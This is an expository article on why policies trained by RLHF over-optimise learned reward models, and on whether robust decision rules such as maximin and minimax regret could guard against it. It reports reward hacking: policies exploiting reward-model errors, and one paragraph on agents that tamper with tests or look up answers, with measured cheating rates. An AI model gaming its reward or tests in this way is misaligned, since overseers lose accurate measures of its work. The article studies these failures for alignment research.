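# Robust decision rules as protection against over-optimising learned reward models

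## How a policy comes to exploit a reward model fitted to limited feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good work. People compare pairs of outputs, and a statistical model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which outputs people will prefer. The system is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is fitted to a limited number of comparisons, some of its scores are wrong, and hard training towards high scores tends to favour outputs whose scores are too high. The score then keeps rising while the outputs get worse by the standard people used to compare them, which is usually called over-optimisation.

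Robust decision rules are one proposed protection against over-optimising a learned reward model. They come from decision theory, where they are used when someone can list the possibilities but has no single estimate they can trust. In RLHF, a robust rule would compare policies across all the reward functions consistent with the feedback, instead of relying on the one fitted reward model. Whether that could help depends on how the policy comes to exploit the reward model.

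### From comparisons to a reward model

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, that means the probability of each response to each prompt. The true reward measures how good each response is by the standard people care about, and nobody observes it directly. RLHF usually starts from a policy already trained to imitate human-written demonstrations. This starting policy also serves as the reference policy, the trusted behaviour from which later changes are measured.

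Each data point is just a person's preference between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Comparisons are popular because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

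To get from choices to scores, most systems assume the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two responses have equal rewards, a person is predicted to prefer each one 50% of the time. The higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Fitting the reward model means searching for the function r that makes people's actual choices most probable. In practice, r is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next word.

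Only differences in reward enter the formula. Adding 10 to every response's score leaves all the predicted choices the same, so comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of the reward. Liu and colleagues point out that the data identify only those features of the reward function that change the difference within some compared pair. The reward model's output on everything else is extrapolation.

### Optimising against the scores

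The policy trains on the reward model as a proxy for the true reward. The two common ways to optimise against this proxy both need a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the reference policy. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response drawn from the new policy, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, and the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero if the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy puts more weight on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. For example, if a policy always gives one particular response, and the reference policy gives that response 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

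Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy step by step to raise the average score, usually minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy that maximises this combination gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's score. When β is large, this policy stays close to the reference, but as β shrinks, the exponential factor dominates and probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses.

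Best-of-n needs no training at all. Draw n responses from the reference policy, and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is, to a good approximation,

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which for n = 1,000 comes to about 5.9 nats. The formula comes from ranking. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, according to how its score compares with the rest of the reference policy's output. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, whereas the best of n draws has a rank with density n·u^(n−1). That density is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one, so averaging its logarithm gives the divergence. Many papers treated the result as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact if individual responses are so rare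 that n draws almost never contain a repeat. It can also be far off: with just two equally likely responses, the true divergence never passes log 2 ≈ 0.69, however large n gets.

### Why choosing the highest score favours errors

Even if a reward model is right on average and its errors are pure noise, the response with the highest score will usually be worse than its score suggests. Suppose the true quality of 100 candidate responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors follow another bell curve with the same standard deviation, independent of quality. The highest score will be about 3.5 above the average, but the true quality of that response will be only about 1.8 above. This is because picking the highest score selects for errors in a response's favour as well as for quality.

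This is a mild problem, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula that shows why. With normally distributed worth and noise, the expected true worth of a response is a fixed fraction of its score (both measured from their averages), and the fraction is

Var(worth) / (Var(worth) + Var(noise)).

In the example, that fraction is one half. Because the fraction is fixed and positive, true worth still rises whenever the score does. With 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the winner's score rises to about 4.6 and its worth to about 2.3. The trainer gets half the worth that the scores indicated, but has no reason to stop raising the score. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

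For the true reward to fall, the errors must be of a different kind: concentrated at the top of the scale, on responses that the reference policy seldom produces. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a tiny example, and a version of it with simple numbers runs as follows. The reference policy gives a careful response 49% of the time, a passable one 49% of the time and a flashy one 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which is 1 for the flashy response and 0 for the others. So the scores are 0.54 for the careful response, 0.36 for the passable one and 0.64 for the flashy one. On typical output from the reference policy this reward model looks fine, since it ranks careful above passable and the flashy response hardly ever turns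 up. Best-of-n then gives:

| n | Chance that the flashy response wins | Average score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A little selection mostly replaces passable responses with careful ones, which raises true acceptability. More selection increasingly picks responses from the 2%. By n = 20, true acceptability is already below where it started, although the score has risen throughout. Reinforcement learning produces the same rise and fall in true acceptability as the penalty β shrinks.

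Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and illustrate it with answer length. Suppose that the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons. A reward model can reasonably learn from them that longer is always better, and optimisation will then push answers to lengths at which that is false. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned a less reasonable rule, giving high scores to responses containing apologies.

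### The measurements of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Plotting the rise and fall for a real language model is expensive because it takes fresh human ratings at every stage of the optimisation. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the rest. Then they optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

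The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·log d)

(This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty above.) Roughly, α measures how much each step away from the reference policy gains at first, and β how quickly the gains erode. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gently. Both keep falling without limit. The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve still fitted when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small changes.

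Gaussian noise alone cannot make the gold score fall, so something else must cause the decline. Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting the mild selection effect and β as reflecting mostly the extremal effect. They present this only as an interpretation of the fit, but it agrees with their finding that larger proxy reward models have a smaller β, as one would expect if larger models extrapolate better.

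With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Extra passes over the same comparisons did not make up for the lack of information. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons left the loss on held-out pairs at 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing, while one pass through 8,000 brought it down to 0.655. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

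The KL penalty is the standard precaution in RLHF. Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with penalties of various strengths and plotted the gold score against the policy's KL distance from its starting point. All the runs lay on the same curve, and a stronger penalty only made a run stop earlier along it, much like stopping the training by hand. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but produced no measurable gain in the gold score. The researchers warn that this could depend on their particular training settings. If it holds more widely, a KL penalty can limit the damage but cannot steer the policy towards better responses at the same distance, and someone still has to decide where to stop without seeing the gold score.

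KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation across methods. Reinforcement learning produced a far larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so 10 nats corresponds to different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

All these curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For one test question, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was some text about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an explanation of potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored this explanation above the correct answer, so its scores can be wrong too. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, but not the gap between the labels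 and what people really want, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. In a well-known example of this second gap, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look, from the camera's angle, as though it were grasping a ball.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization is the best known, train the policy directly on the comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on summarising Reddit posts, using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Quality again rose and then fell. When the policy was allowed to move far from the reference, it often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The curve that Gao and colleagues used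 for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. These methods still learn a reward function implicitly, through the policy's own probabilities, so it makes sense that they have the same problem.

### Learned rewards in 2026

Developers now rely somewhat less on learned reward models than they did then. For mathematics and programming, they can often check answers automatically and train on the results. According to the report on the Chinese model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rule-based checks and test cases cover tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek has replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a response before judging it. It also uses training data built around rubrics (lists of explicit criteria). The same network serves as both policy and judge, and reinforcement learning improves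 its judging along with its answers. This method needs only a small set of human annotations. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 also suggest the use of rubric-like criteria, though developers often document these practices only in part. It is therefore hard to say how much of current training depends on learned judgement.

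DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but there is some reason for doubt because a judge of this kind is still a proxy. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy and judge that adapt to each other can end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by repeating the proxy-and-gold design with rubrics. A cheap language model graded a policy's medical answers during training, and a stronger model from another company graded the policy every 20 steps on a separate medical test. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240 the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's score on the same test answers kept climbing, to 72%. On science questions the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600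 steps. If the cheap judge were too lenient by a constant amount, its own scores would be higher, but the gold score would not fall. The gold score could fall if the gold judge's errors changed as the policy changed, so the team also checked which criteria the cheap judge wrongly passed, and found template-like shortcuts. To reduce the problem, they hid a random part of the rubric at each step so that the policy could not consistently target any one criterion. With about half the criteria hidden, the fall on science questions shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4.

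Exploitation also occurs in products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to talk so much about goblins and gremlins. A reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality favoured responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without the setting, probably helped by later training on the models' own output. It harmed nobody, but the reward's designers had not foreseen the flaw, and users were complaining before anyone found the cause. In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) studies learned rewards that score a robot's work from images, and uses the exponential formula above to predict, before any training, which failures optimisation will amplify.

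Most of this year's news about reward hacking concerns agents that tamper with tests or look up the answers, which is a different problem from exploiting a fitted reward model. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that the exploits have become more sophisticated as models have improved, with mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the testing company Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures measure how agents behave towards a scorer during a task rather than how a fitted reward model holds up under optimisation, so a low figure is no evidence that the reward models used to train the agent were sound.

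### What the comparisons leave open

In every case with a fitted reward model, the policy ended up somewhere that the feedback provided little information about. One can make this precise by identifying which reward functions the feedback rules out.

Some of the uncertainty is sampling error. If 100 people compare the same two responses and 70 prefer A, the Bradley–Terry estimate of the difference in reward is log(70/30) ≈ 0.85, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.3. With four times as many people, the interval would be half as wide.

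Comparisons alone cannot determine the rewards of responses unlike those compared. In the answer-length example, suppose that every answer in the data has fewer than 300 words. One reward function keeps increasing with length, while another is identical up to 300 words and then drops steeply. Both give the same difference in reward for every compared pair, so they fit the data equally well, and a million more comparisons of answers under 300 words would not distinguish them. A policy that maximises the first function will write very long answers, where the two functions differ.

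Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response. The fit then depends only on the weights times the differences in features within each compared pair. If a feature never differs within a pair, its weight can take any value without changing the fit. In a real reward model, training still gives such a weight some value, but that value depends on the network and its starting point, not on people's preferences.

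The uncertainty set is the collection of reward functions that remain possible given the feedback so far. One way to build it is to keep every function in a chosen family that explains the observed choices almost as well as the best-fitting one. Another is to take all the functions within some distance of the fitted reward model, which *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls an "ambiguity set". A substitute that takes less computation is an ensemble of separately trained reward models, whose disagreement serves as a sign of uncertainty. Each method requires choosing a family, a margin or a distance, and none guarantees that the set contains the true reward function.

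How much the members of the set disagree about a policy depends on coverage, meaning how well the feedback data represent the responses that the policy produces. Coverage is usually good for the reference policy, because most of the compared responses came from it or from a similar policy. Optimisation reduces coverage by moving the policy away from the reference policy. Collecting comparisons on the new policy's responses restores some coverage, but this requires more labelling and helps only until the policy moves again.

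Suppose a trainer has such a set of reward models, has no more feedback for now, and must choose one policy to deploy. Maximising the single best-fitting reward model is one decision rule, but it ignores the rest of the set. Maximin chooses the policy whose lowest value across the set is highest. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best available policy is smallest. Other rules require improvement on a trusted policy, or average over the set with extra weight on the bad cases. None of these rules adds feedback. Can a decision rule still make up for the missing information, and how much improvement would the trainer have to give up for it?

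## Maximin, minimax regret and expected value compared

Take a trainer who has narrowed the choice to three policies for answering questions. Policy S stays close to the reference policy and gives short answers. Policy H hedges, with somewhat longer answers. Policy E exploits the fitted reward model, which gives its highest scores to very long answers. Three reward functions, R1, R2 and R3, explain the comparisons equally well. Under R1 and R2 the very long answers really are the best, whereas under R3 they are terrible. The table shows each policy's value, meaning the average reward of its responses:

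| Policy | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 9 | −20 |
| H | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| S | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### How each rule chooses

Write V(π, R) for the value of policy π under reward function R. The rules are:

- Expected value: give each reward function a weight w(R), with the weights adding up to 1, and choose the π with the highest sum of w(R)·V(π, R).
- Maximin: choose the π for which the minimum of V(π, R) over the uncertainty set is highest.
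- Minimax regret: the regret of π under R is the highest value that any available policy has under R, minus V(π, R). Choose the π whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest.

With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, expected value picks E, which averages 6.55 against 6.05 for H and 3 for S. Maximin picks S, because S never falls below 3, while H can fall to 2 and E to −20. For minimax regret, we compare each policy with the best one in each column:

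| Policy | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Regret under R3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| H | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| S | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

Minimax regret picks H, although H is not the best policy under any of the three reward functions.

Each of these choices is open to objection. E takes a 10% risk of disaster. Compared with H, S gives up 4 points under R1 and 3 under R2 to gain 1 under R3. H seems a sensible compromise, but expected value would also pick it if the trainer gave R3 slightly more weight. If R1 and R2 share the remaining weight equally, expected value picks E when R3 has less than 12% of the weight, H from there to about 78%, and S above that.

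Using regret instead of value matters only because the trainer looks at the worst case. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, note that minimising average regret is the same as maximising average value. Average regret is the average best achievable value minus the policy's average value, and the first term is the same for every policy.

A trainer could also mix policies, say by sending 8% of questions to E and the rest to H. Mixing can't raise expected value above that of the better policy, since an average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, but it can reduce the maximum regret. This mixture has a regret of 2.76 under all three reward functions, slightly better than the 3 that H guarantees alone. Lim and Park explain that in well-behaved problems, a minimax-regret choice also maximises expected value for some "least favourable" weights. Here those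 weights put 12% on R3, the point at which E and H have equal expected value.

### Zero points and scales

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so no amount of such feedback can distinguish R3 from R3 plus 2. Adding 2 changes the R3 column to −18, 4 and 5. The lowest value of H is now 4, while that of S is still 3, so maximin switches from S to H even though the responses and the people are the same. Adding 27 instead makes maximin pick E, whose values become 10, 9 and 7. If we subtract 30, every value under R3 is below every value under R1 and R2, so maximin maximises R3 and ignores the other two.

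Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, study this last situation in economics, where payoffs may really be lower in a recession than in a boom. In their example, one act pays 0 in the bad state and 20 in the good one, and another pays 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second, giving up 10 in the good state to gain 1 in the bad one. They show that if the two states' possible payoffs never overlap, the usual arguments for maximin are equally consistent with looking only at the good state. If reward functions have arbitrary zero points, whether their ranges overlap is also arbitrary.

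Regret does not have this problem. Adding a constant to R3 raises every value in the column, including the best, by the same amount, so the differences stay the same. This holds even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt, because every policy faces the same prompts. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, gives an example in which one of three coins has a different denomination from the other two, and a person guesses whether it is a penny or a dime. Whatever the guess, the person also pays a tax of 10 if the coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. The guess does not affect the tax or the bonus, so both cancel out of the regrets and of expected-value comparisons. A trainer who uses maximin has to fix a common zero, and the value of the reference policy is the natural candidate.

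Scale is harder to deal with. The Bradley–Terry formula sets a scale, but it measures how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much the difference between two answers matters. Nearly everyone might prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, while people split evenly between a safe medical answer and a dangerous one because few can tell which is which. The scale also depends on how careful the annotators are, because careless choices are closer to 50:50 and so shrink the fitted differences in reward.

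Minimax regret is sensitive to the scale of each reward function. If we divide R3 by 10, the largest regret of E falls from 23 to 2.3 and minimax regret picks E. If we multiply R3 by 8, the regret of H under R3 rises to 8 and minimax regret picks S, whose largest regret is 7. Expected value depends on scale too, since multiplying a reward function by 8 has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying its weight by 8.

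One possible normalisation gives the best available policy a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0 under each reward function. In the example, H has a largest regret of 0.5, while E and S both reach 1. Since the best value is 1 under every reward function, regret is 1 minus value, so maximin and minimax regret always agree. This normalisation assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally under every reward function. Losing 23 points by choosing E under R3 counts the same as losing 7 by choosing S under R1. If R3 describes serious harm, the normalisation removes the extra weight of the losses the trainer most wanted to avoid. Dividing by the spread of rewards over the reference policy's responses avoids this problem, but assumes that the spread on ordinary responses is a good guide to how much the unusual ones matter.

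### How the rules respond to evidence

Abraham Wald, the statistician who founded this theory of decisions, proposed the worst-case rule in its maximin form. Savage preferred regret, which he called "loss" because he found "regret" too emotional. He thought maximin untenable for statistics, and gave the example of a person whose ladder may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another has a payoff of −1 whatever the ladder's condition. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective.

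Suppose the person can test the ladder for free, and the test is right 90% of the time. Using the ladder only if it passes gives an average of −1.9 if it is defective and 0.8 if it is sound. Under maximin, the person throws the ladder away untested, because a certain −1 is better than −1.9. Under minimax regret, the person relies on the test, because doing so has a regret of at most 0.9, whereas throwing the ladder away has a regret of 2 if it is sound.

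Maximin can make a trainer refuse useful feedback in the same way, if one reward function gives every policy a low score regardless of the feedback. This objection applies to planning in advance. If the trainer first collects the feedback, removes the reward functions that the feedback makes implausible and then applies maximin to the rest, the feedback can change which policy is chosen.

Planning in advance can also go wrong with minimax regret. Lim and Park apply a known minimax-regret rule to an experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. About half of them learned how many other men supported women working outside the home, and the experimenters then recorded who signed his wife up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed up, against 1 of the 16 others. A conventional test favours giving the information (p = 0.041), but the minimax-regret rule withholds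 it. The rule adds two terms:

(size of uninformed group) × (difference in sign-up rates) + (difference in group sizes) × (informed men's rate − ½).

Here that is about 2.7 − 3.7, which is negative. The informed group happens to be larger and its sign-up rate is below one half, so the second term outweighs the evidence that the information helped. Lim and Park find 18 subgroups in which the rule withholds the information even though a test at the 10% level or stricter would favour providing it.

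They recommend minimising regret over the possibilities still plausible after seeing the data. A trainer would use an uncertainty set of reward functions in the same way. In this experiment, following this rule means providing the information whenever the estimated effect is positive, however uncertain the estimate.

Minimax regret is less cautious than one might expect from a worst-case rule. Suppose a new policy's estimated improvement over the reference is 1, with a plausible range of −2 to 4. Deploying it could lose 2 and keeping the reference could forgo 4, so minimax regret selects the new policy. It would also do so if the range were −9 to 11. Maximin, with the reference policy's value set to 0, keeps the reference in both cases. Minimax regret selects the reference only if the possible loss from switching exceeds the possible gain, as it does for E in the example. It therefore doesn't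 protect against an inflated estimate when the range is symmetric around that estimate, and optimisation against a reward model tends to select policies with inflated estimates.

Savage also gives a case in which guarding against the worst case does more harm than good. Someone tosses a coin 100,000 times and estimates its chance of heads, with a loss equal to the squared error. The minimax estimate is the observed fraction of heads, moved slightly towards one half. This adjustment reduces the expected loss by about 0.6% for a fair coin, but it helps only if the true chance is within about 4 percentage points of one half. Most people would use the unadjusted fraction, which has an expected loss more than a third lower than the minimax estimate's if the true chance is 80%.

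### New options can change the choice

Now add a policy D that gives one-word answers, with values of 0, 0 and 12. The best value under R3 rises from 3 to 12, so every other policy's regret under R3 rises by 9:

| Policy | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Regret under R3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| H | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| S | 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

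Adding D changes the minimax-regret choice from H to S, even though the trainer does not choose D. The maximin choice is still S, and the expected-value choice is still E. If the trainer can mix policies, the minimax-regret choice becomes about 59% H and 41% D. Savage shows that even when mixing is allowed, adding an option can change the choice from one existing option to another while the new option goes unused.

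The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to the rule for this reason in 1954. Savage compares the behaviour to a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese today, he will have duck instead of chicken. He agrees that it would be absurd to call duck the customer's best option, but replies that nobody claims minimax regret identifies the best option. He regards it as a rule of thumb for people who cannot say which option is best, and finds it acceptable mainly when the largest regret it allows is small compared with the possible losses from the serious alternatives. He also describes a banquet committee that is about to agree on chicken, hears that goose is available, and compromises on duck. That would not be strange, because the new option changes what each member has to give up.

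The defence is partly convincing in the example. Before D appeared, choosing H meant giving up at most 1 point under R3, and now it means giving up 10. The trainer should care about this increase only if D's score under R3 is real. The 1972 preface to Savage's book is much more critical of the approach and lists minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

The consequences are worse when an optimiser keeps finding new policies. In principle, the trainer could measure regret against every possible policy, so no option would be new, but in practice the benchmark is the best policy found so far. If D's value under R3 is x instead of 12, minimax regret picks H when x is below 9, S when x is between 9 and 13, and D when x is above 13. Suppose the optimiser finds a string of nonsense to which R3 wrongly gives a reward of 1,000. Every other policy now has a regret of almost 1,000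 or more under R3, while the nonsense's largest regret is only 10, so minimax regret chooses the nonsense.

This is over-optimisation again, caused by a single faulty reward function in the uncertainty set. Expected value with a 10% weight on R3 switches to D later, when x reaches 65.5. Maximin never picks D, because D's value under R1 is 0. But maximin is vulnerable to the opposite error, because one reward function that wrongly gives a good policy a very low value is enough to make it reject that policy.

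### What the axioms require

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by the general requirements, or axioms, that they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag give an updated version of the results. Maximin and minimax regret share six requirements, here restated for policies and reward functions:

- Ordering: for any given menu of policies, the rule ranks all of them consistently.
- Symmetry: relabelling the policies or the reward functions makes no difference.
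- Domination: a policy with a higher value under every reward function ranks higher.
- Continuity: if a ranking holds all along a sequence of menus, it also holds for the menu that they approach.
- Column duplication: listing a reward function twice makes no difference.
- Convexity: a 50:50 mixture of two equally ranked policies is at least as good as either.

Maximin is the only rule that satisfies these six conditions together with certainty-independence and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding a policy never changes how the existing ones rank against each other. Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies the six together with independence, which is stronger than certainty-independence, and a weaker condition about added policies. Both results hold only if the reward functions' ranges of possible values overlap.

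Independence concerns a risk the trainer cannot avoid. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the chosen policy is deployed, and a 50% chance that a fixed fallback, with values of 0, 0 and 4, is deployed instead. The fallback is the same whichever policy the trainer chooses, so it seems it should not affect the choice. But the average values are now 5, 4.5 and −8 for E, 3.5, 3 and 3 for H, and 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5 for S. Maximin switches from S to H, and so violates independence. All the regrets halve, so minimax regret still picks H. The fallback halves all the values and then adds 2 to the R3 column, so this is the zero-point problem again. Maximin does satisfy certainty-independence, which only covers fallbacks that have the same value under every reward function.

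Minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition, under which adding a policy leaves the ranking of the others unchanged if the new policy is not uniquely best under any reward function. D is uniquely best under R3, so the condition does not apply. If D's value under R3 were only 3, equal to that of S, adding it would not affect the ranking.

The proof for maximin has three steps once all the values are on a common range. Symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives show that only the collection of a policy's values matters, not which value belongs to which reward function. Domination and column duplication then show that only the highest and lowest values matter. A rule could still weigh these two against each other, as Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 (*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, 2020). Convexity rules this out, so only the lowest value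 matters. Any weight on the highest value would make a policy with values 0, 1, 0 as good as one with 0, 0, 1, and both better than their mixture with 0, 0.5, 0.5.

Expected value satisfies full independence and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but gives up symmetry or column duplication. With equal weights on R1, R2 and R3, it picks H, but if R1 is listed seven times, it picks E. This matters for ensembles, whose members may be near-copies because they learned from the same data. Copies don't affect maximin or minimax regret.

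Later economists replaced the list of possibilities with a set of probability distributions over it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 rule ranks each option by its lowest expected value over the set. If the weight on R3 could be anything from 5% to 20%, with R1 and R2 sharing the rest, the lowest expected values would be 3.6 for E, 5.6 for H and 3 for S, so this rule picks H. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) explains that the full independence axiom leads to a single probability distribution if the ranking of options can't depend on the menu, and that weakening the axiom to certainty-independence allows a set.

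Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) similarly gives axioms for minimax regret. Lim and Park restate them, including independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. This axiom applies when options are added to a menu and, whichever possibility is true, some original option is among the best on the enlarged menu. The addition must then either leave the choices from the original menu unchanged or replace them all with new options. Choices can still depend on the menu in other ways, violating independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stoye takes such violations as evidence that the decision-maker is acting without a single probability distribution in mind.

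Savage had already seen, roughly, that choosing a rule that does not depend on the menu of available options and respects independence-like principles is practically the same as choosing probabilities. A trainer who refuses to assign weights to the reward functions must therefore accept a rule that depends either on arbitrary zero points or on the menu of available policies. The trainer can at least fix the zero points of learned reward functions by convention, but nobody can say in advance which policies an optimiser will find.

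### When there is no single true reward

So far we have considered the case where one of the reward functions is right but the trainer doesn't know which. People's preferences may instead be incomplete, so that no single reward function describes them.

Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* explains the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness. Incompleteness is tentative when someone has not yet managed to compare two options, and assertive when they deny that the options are comparable. In Gray's example, someone choosing between saving a life and winning some money might rank neither above the other, even after a small increase in the prize. This cannot be indifference, because if saving the life and winning the original prize were equally good, winning the larger prize would be better than saving the life.

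More feedback can help with tentative incompleteness, since people may make up their minds. It cannot resolve assertive incompleteness, and forcing annotators to pick one of two answers will produce data that look like noise. But Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging.

One response is to accept any policy unless another has a higher value under every permissible reward function. E, H and S all pass this test, because different functions rank each pair differently. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Isaac Levi likewise argues that a rational choice under unresolved conflict need only be "admissible", not optimal. If "admissible" means best by some permissible standard, E and S pass. H is not the best under R1, R2 or R3, so it passes only if weighted compromises between them are also permissible.

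The rules from the table can still be used, but they mean something different. In expected value, the weights now represent how much each set of values counts rather than the probability that it is right, and feedback about facts cannot settle that. Maximin guarantees a minimum level by every permissible standard. Minimax regret keeps the largest shortfall from the best option, by any of these standards, as small as possible. This resembles Savage's version of the rule for groups, where the group picks the option whose largest loss in any member's opinion is smallest. He notes that it is "flagrantly undemocratic", because the number of people who hold an opinion makes no difference.

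Both worst-case rules have a more serious problem with scale when several reward functions are permissible and none is true. There may then be no fact about whether a regret of 23 under one function is worse than a regret of 7 under another. If one function were true, the trainer could at least ask how bad a regret of 23 would be.

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) proposes a rule that avoids the comparison. It drops the assumption that people can rank every pair of options and adds an inertia assumption, that people keep the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. Bewley's theory is about uncertain beliefs, so a person prefers an alternative only if it is better under every probability distribution they consider possible. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes this from indecision about tastes, where several utility functions replace the several distributions.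 The reward-function version requires an alternative to beat the status quo under every reward function in the set.

Inertia prevents a series of swaps from leaving the trainer with a worse policy. Suppose that a trainer is willing to replace one policy with another whenever neither is better. The trainer could move from S to H, and then from H to a policy with a value of 2.5 under every reward function, since this policy beats H under R3. The final policy is worse than S by every standard. With inertia, the trainer would have refused the first swap. *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000) justifies the inertia assumption on the grounds that it avoids such inconsistent sequences.

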